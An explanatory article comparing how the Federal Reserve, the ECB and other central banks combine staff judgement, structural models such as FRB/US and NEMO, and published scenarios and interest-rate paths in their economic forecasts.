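The Federal Reserve keeps its staff's forecast separate from those of its policymakers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington produce the staff forecast, while Board members and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks each write their own. These policymakers meet eight times a year as the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). Before each meeting they receive the Tealbook, a staff briefing that replaced the Greenbook in 2010. The Federal Reserve releases the staff's projections only after five years, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets*, so outsiders can study the routine in detail only up to 2020.

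### The staff baseline at the Federal Reserve Board

The Federal Reserve's baseline forecast starts with specialists in different parts of the economy. Laurence Meyer, then a Federal Reserve governor, explains in *Economic Modeling* (1997) that the specialists consult econometric models but do not have to follow them. They work from shared assumptions and revise their figures in rounds until the parts fit together.

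Suppose the specialists first assume that incomes will grow by 2%, and their spending forecasts add up to GDP growth of 2.6%. Higher output means higher incomes, so they start again from 2.6%. If each extra point of income growth adds 0.3 points to GDP growth, the next total is 2.78%, and after a few more rounds the figures settle at about 2.9%. A model would reach the same answer by solving all its equations together, but doing it by hand lets each specialist add information that no equation contains, such as news of a strike.

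The staff also need a path for the federal funds rate, and they take it from a policy rule. In earlier Tealbooks, Federal Reserve staff used this one:

*interest rate = 0.85 × interest rate last quarter + 0.15 × (long-run real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + α × output gap)*

The long-run real rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate expected in the long run, and α sets the response to the output gap. Suppose the interest rate was 4% last quarter, the long-run real rate is 1%, inflation is 3%, the target is 2% and the output gap is zero. The part in brackets comes to 4.5%, but the interest rate rises only to about 4.08% because it moves 15% of the way towards that level each quarter. The staff described a different version of the rule as roughly capturing policymakers' recent views. The path is therefore an assumption about policy, and policymakers are not committed to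 following it.

The baseline can differ greatly from the forecast of the Board's main model, FRB/US. Adrian and colleagues cite the December 2018 Tealbook, in which the staff forecast US growth of 2.4% for 2019 and FRB/US forecast 1.1%. The first official estimate of growth that year was 2.3%. One year is weak evidence that judgement forecasts better than the model, but the gap of 1.3 percentage points between the two forecasts shows that the baseline was not simply FRB/US with small corrections.

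### What FRB/US adds

Federal Reserve staff use FRB/US mainly to estimate how the baseline forecast would change under other assumptions, such as a stronger dollar. They add the estimated change to the specialists' forecast.

Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026), in *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*, collected 1,265 scenarios that staff had shown to the FOMC. In the 2000s and 2010s, a typical briefing contained six or seven. A large team produced the baseline, while staff usually built each scenario with one model, some judgement and far fewer resources.

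Before 1996 the Federal Reserve's staff relied on an older model that drew frequent complaints. Alan Blinder, then a governor, told the committee in 1994 that "nobody has to believe these numbers" but that he knew of no better source. FRB/US, which replaced that model, treated expectations more convincingly, and the number of scenarios grew quickly after its launch. In the 2010s staff used DSGE models more often, especially SIGMA for shocks from abroad. For one scenario in December 2020 they combined a small DSGE model with a model of how a virus spreads.

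Herbst and colleagues found that the most accurate scenarios often anticipated major developments, even when they misjudged their size. This is a generous test, because with six or seven scenarios in each briefing, one will often be close by chance.

Staff also use FRB/US to produce ranges of uncertainty around the baseline. They run the model many times with random shocks and measure how widely the results spread. The ranges are nearly symmetric and do not reflect current financial conditions, so they cannot provide warning of a crisis. In 2017 the staff added a statistical estimate of risk over the next year that does respond to those conditions.

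Judgement also affects the choice of these tools. In April 2019 the staff introduced a two-year version of the risk estimate because the one-year version could show balanced risks when they saw larger dangers further ahead. They had good reason to look further ahead, but a tool they added because the old one missed their concerns is a weaker check on those concerns.

### From the baseline to a decision

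Federal Reserve staff also use FRB/US for policy advice. Stanley Fischer, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, gave an example from 2011 in his speech *I'd Rather Have Bob Solow Than an Econometric Model, But* (Fischer, 2017). The outlook worsened that summer, and the August baseline kept the federal funds rate near zero for three quarters longer than the June one. Staff then used FRB/US to calculate the best interest rate path, taking the new baseline as given. The best date for the first rate rise moved back by about a year.

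In August the FOMC changed its guidance on how long rates would stay exceptionally low from "for an extended period" to "at least through mid-2013", and longer-term interest rates fell. Fischer thinks a model simulation can support a decision but rarely fully justifies it, and that the committee should always discuss the economic reasoning first.

Four times a year the policymakers also publish their own projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and the interest rate. Each policymaker assumes the policy he or she considers appropriate, which may not be the one the committee will choose. Fischer notes that the public often mistakes these interest rate paths for a plan.

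The median projections are also hard to interpret because, taken together, they may not match any one policymaker's view. Suppose three policymakers favour interest rates of 3%, 4% and 5%, and expect inflation of 2.2%, 2.6% and 2.4% respectively. The median interest rate is 4% and the median inflation forecast is 2.4%, but the policymaker who favours 4% expects inflation of 2.6%.

### Judgement and the inflation of 2021

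The staff's judgement did not prevent large errors after the pandemic. In March 2021 they expected core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to be 2.2% that year. Peneva, Rudd and Villar (2025), in *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast Errors since 2019*, show that this forecast already allowed for supply bottlenecks. The staff also assumed that unusually low unemployment would later raise inflation more than their standard equation implied. They kept both effects small because they had almost no comparable episodes to learn from.

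By June core inflation had reached an estimated 3.5%. Cars and travel accounted for more than 70% of the acceleration since March, so the staff thought the acceleration was temporary. In October they raised their forecast for the year to 4.0%, but the figure available in January was 4.6%. They continued to underpredict inflation until late 2022. The individual judgements were reasonable at the time, but nearly all the errors were in the same direction.

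The staff responded by using new kinds of data on shortages, adjusting their inflation models and building extra tools. They kept the assumption that long-term inflation expectations would stay near the target, and Peneva and colleagues think this served them well. Bernanke advised the Bank of England not to build the same assumption into its new system. These positions are compatible because an assumption can hold in one episode and still be dangerous to build in permanently.

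### The New York Fed's pair of models

The Reserve Banks also have their own models. Staff at the New York Fed used to base their scenarios on expert judgement. By December 2017, the date of the last briefing now public, they were combining the bank's DSGE model with a Bayesian VAR containing the 31 Tealbook variables they considered most important.

The DSGE model explains a scenario, while the VAR supplies conditional forecasts and a check against past correlations. Unlike the staff in Washington, the New York Fed's staff used judgement to give each scenario a probability, then combined the scenarios into a full distribution.

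Policymakers could also see what other DSGE models predicted. *System DSGE Project Forecasts* (Akinci, 2018), a December 2018 memo for the FOMC, brought together forecasts from four such models, maintained by the Board and the Reserve Banks of New York, Philadelphia and Chicago. The committee could compare these forecasts with the staff's 2.4%, but none of them replaced the baseline.

### The ECB's set of models

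The ECB does more of its forecasting with its large models. ECB-BASE, a semi-structural model similar in design to FRB/US, treats the euro area as a single economy. ECB-MC applies the same design separately to Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands.

The third main model, NAWM II, is a DSGE model of the euro area. It replaced an earlier version in 2020 and adds a banking sector, so staff can estimate the effects of ECB bond purchases. In the model, these purchases raise the value of banks' assets, so banks can lend more and at lower rates. The staff also keep smaller "satellite" models around the main ones, including Bayesian VARs and models for particular topics.

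DSGE models have closer ties to academic research, so the ECB has had to justify keeping its semi-structural models. Ciccarelli and colleagues argue that semi-structural models make it easier to cover several countries, use detailed data and add the views of country experts. Staff can also change one part without rebuilding the rest. During the pandemic, they quickly attached a model of infections to ECB-BASE and used it to estimate the economic effects of lockdowns.

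The euro area's national central banks have made a similar choice. In *Review of macroeconomic modelling in the Eurosystem*, Darracq Paries, Notarpietro and colleagues (2021) surveyed these banks and the ECB, which together form the Eurosystem. The vast majority of the national banks used large semi-structural models for projections and preferred DSGE models for scenarios and policy analysis.

### How the euro area's central banks agree on one projection

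Every June and December, staff of the ECB and the national central banks produce a joint projection. The ECB (2016) describes the routine in *A guide to the Eurosystem/ECB staff macroeconomic projection exercises*, which it still offers as the account of its procedures:

1. Everyone starts from the same assumptions. Interest rates follow market expectations, oil prices follow futures markets, and exchange rates stay at their average over the latest ten working days.
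2. Each national central bank forecasts its own economy. ECB staff separately forecast every country and the euro area as a whole.
3. In a call about each country, its central bank discusses the forecast with an ECB expert and a reviewer from another national bank.
4. A working group of forecasters settles the remaining disagreements, and the national banks revise their figures. This usually takes two rounds.
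5. ECB staff add up the national forecasts, and a committee of senior staff completes the report.

Staff also check that the countries' trade forecasts are consistent. If the Dutch forecast had exports to Germany growing by 5% while the German forecast had imports from the Netherlands growing by 2%, one of them would have to change. The process resembles the Federal Reserve's rounds of revision, except that the specialists work for different institutions.

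Statistical models matter most at the start. The national banks forecast inflation month by month for 11 months, separately for food, energy, services and other goods, and the quarterly projections have to match these figures. Short-term GDP forecasts also give the main models their starting point. In March and September, ECB staff produce the projections, and the national banks contribute only the short-term inflation forecasts.

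As a check, ECB staff also calculate what the models would have predicted without some of the judgement. A "projection update" starts from the previous projection, including its judgement, and adds new data and assumptions. A "conditional forecast" uses the new data and assumptions but drops the old judgement. Ciccarelli and colleagues compare their root mean squared errors (RMSEs) since March 2021 with those of the published projections:

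| RMSE four quarters ahead, percentage points | GDP growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Published projection | 0.97 | 4.36 |
| Projection update | 1.08 | 4.42 |
| Conditional forecast | 1.29 | 4.37 |

The published projections had an RMSE 25% lower for growth than the forecasts without the old judgement, but almost the same RMSE for inflation. All three started from the same short-term forecasts, so the comparison mostly measures judgement about later quarters. It covers only a few unusual years, but in those years judgement did not reduce the ECB's largest errors.

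Staff produce the projections. According to the ECB's *About the macroeconomic projections*, the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, does not endorse them, and they need not reflect its views. The interest rate path used in the projections comes from financial markets, so neither the staff nor the Governing Council chooses it.

### Norges Bank and NEMO

Norges Bank relies more heavily on one model, its DSGE model NEMO. Staff feed NEMO short-term forecasts from sector experts and the bank's System for Averaging Models, along with paths for oil prices, public spending and foreign economies. NEMO then produces the medium-term forecast. According to Canova and colleagues, the bank divides the work this way because short-term forecasting requires processing a lot of data, while medium-term forecasting requires a consistent explanation. Norges Bank's *Models for monetary policy analysis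 and forecasting* still describes this division.

Norges Bank publishes a forecast of its own interest rate with four of its eight policy meetings a year, according to its policy handbook. The model generates a path for the rate by minimising a loss function. Staff and policymakers then apply judgement, and the committee decides. According to the bank's *Monetary Policy Report 4/2025* (2025), the committee discussed the outlook twice in early December 2025 and made its decision on 17 December after considering a staff recommendation.

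An interest rate path chosen to minimise a loss function can be hard to explain, because it depends on the whole forecast at once. In December 2025 Norges Bank introduced a second method, GEORG, which uses a policy rule instead. MNI's *Norges Bank Review* (2025) reports that NEMO behaves roughly the same under the rule as under the loss function. The rule lets staff attribute a change in the interest rate path to changes in the forecasts for particular variables.

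Judgement can still move the published path away from the model's. In December 2024 the model implied that the policy rate might have to stay at 4.5% a little longer, but MNI reported that Norges Bank kept to its earlier guidance to start cutting in the first quarter of 2025. It did not cut until June. The model's path looks better in hindsight, although the bank delayed mainly because inflation rose unexpectedly in early 2025. Outsiders can make this comparison only because Norges Bank shows the contribution of judgement separately.

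### Sweden, Canada and New Zealand

The central banks of Sweden, Canada and New Zealand work in a similar way. They use short-term indicators, statistical models and sector experts to forecast the next quarter or two, and a core model to extend the forecast further. In all three, as in Norway, policy responds to the economy within the forecast. They differ in which model they use and what they publish.

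Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, replaced its RAMSES model around 2020 with MAJA, a DSGE model that covers Sweden and its main trading partners. The Riksbank's Executive Board decides on the interest rate path and the forecast together and publishes both. Members who disagree with the path can say so publicly, which makes it clear who is responsible for the forecast.

The Bank of Canada has two main models, the DSGE model ToTEM and the semi-structural model LENS. Staff can compare the two when the models give different predictions of how a shock will spread. The bank's Governing Council is responsible for the published forecast. The forecast shows inflation returning to target, but the bank does not publish with it the interest rate path it thinks this will require.

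The Reserve Bank of New Zealand has published interest rate projections since 1997, longer than any of the others. In the mid-2010s it replaced a large DSGE model with a deliberately smaller one, NZSIM. By contrast, Norges Bank enlarged its model, NEMO.

### The spread of scenarios

Central banks other than the Federal Reserve used to use scenarios mainly internally. The pandemic changed this at the ECB. In June 2020 its staff built three scenarios, mild, severe and very severe, and only afterwards chose which one to publish as the baseline. They have used scenarios regularly since, for energy prices, US tariffs and conflict in the Middle East. An economist at the Banque de France has applied Scenario Synthesis to the Eurosystem's June 2025 projections to calculate a policy path that takes account of several outcomes.

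Some central banks have published scenarios without a baseline forecast. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada published two scenarios for US trade policy. It did not say which was more likely, because it thought any baseline would look more precise than its knowledge allowed. The Bank of Canada did this in response to an exceptional shock, whereas the Central Bank of Armenia has adopted an approach based entirely on scenarios.

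Bell, Chavaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty*, compared the publications of 25 central banks. About 25% published scenarios before the pandemic, and about 45% did in 2025. Almost 75% still published fan charts, which show ranges around the central forecast, so scenarios have mostly supplemented fan charts rather than replaced them.

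According to Central Banking's *Scenario analysis widely used to assess risk but communication varies*, 89.4% of 47 central banks that supplied data for a 2025 survey used scenarios in making policy, but fewer than half published them.

A bank that publishes a scenario has to decide what path its interest rate follows in it. The Riksbank, which has published scenarios regularly since 2023, gives a separate interest rate path for each. This is still unusual, and many banks assume the same path as in the central forecast.

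The choice can change the message. Bell and colleagues simulated a rise in demand that would add 2 percentage points to inflation if interest rates stayed on their original path. When the central bank in the model responded, inflation rose by half as much. The simulation with unchanged rates shows why the bank would have to act, but may suggest that it would not. Including the response shows what the bank would do, but inflation then stays so close to the baseline that readers may wonder why rates had to rise. Bell and colleagues suggest publishing both simulations.

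They also warn that a policy rule estimated from past decisions may be a poor guide to what a committee would do in an extreme scenario. The Riksbank's method has the same limit, although its board can use judgement when it chooses the paths.

### The routines compared

| Central bank | Core model | Role of statistical models | Owner of the forecast | Interest rate path | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
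| Federal Reserve Board | FRB/US, beside a judgemental baseline | Inputs for sector specialists; estimates of risk | Staff; each policymaker has a separate forecast | Simple rule in the baseline; policymakers publish their own views | In every regular briefing, released after five years |
| ECB | ECB-BASE and ECB-MC for projections, NAWM II for policy | Short-term forecasts and cross-checks | Staff of the ECB and national central banks | Market expectations | Published regularly since 2020 |
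| Bank of England | COMPASS | First two or three quarters; cross-checks | Staff propose it and a committee majority accepts it | Market expectations | Published; replaced the baseline in April 2026 |
| Norges Bank | NEMO | Short-term forecasts | Staff prepare it and the committee assesses it | The bank's own, published | Occasional |
| Riksbank | MAJA | Short-term forecasts and cross-checks | Executive Board | The bank's own, published | Regular since 2023, each with its own rate path |
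| Bank of Canada | ToTEM and LENS | Short-term forecasts | Governing Council | Responds within the forecast, not published at the time | Replaced the baseline in April 2025 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | NZSIM | Short-term forecasts | Monetary Policy Committee | The bank's own, published | Occasional |

None of these banks takes its whole forecast from one model. Statistical models and sector experts have most influence over the first few quarters, and structural or semi-structural models over the later ones. The Federal Reserve Board differs somewhat, because its specialists stay in charge of the baseline at every horizon.

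The Federal Reserve and the ECB, which cover the largest economies, rely on semi-structural models that many specialists can adjust. The smaller banks tend to organise their work around a DSGE model. Size is probably part of the reason, but the Bank of Canada keeps a model of each kind.

Who owns a central bank's forecast is usually linked to where the forecast's interest rate path comes from. At the Federal Reserve Board and the ECB, the staff own the forecast and the path is a technical assumption, so policymakers can disagree with the forecast without contradicting themselves. In Norway, Sweden and New Zealand, policymakers endorse both the forecast and a published path. The Bank of England is in an awkward position between these two arrangements, because its committee accepts a baseline forecast that depends on an interest rate path it did not choose.

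The choice of interest-rate path also affects scenarios. A bank with its own path can show how it would respond to each outcome. Market expectations provide only one path, so a bank that uses them must either keep that path in every scenario or calculate others with a model. The Bank of England kept the same market path in all three of its April 2026 scenarios, so readers could not tell how far the committee would have let inflation differ between them.
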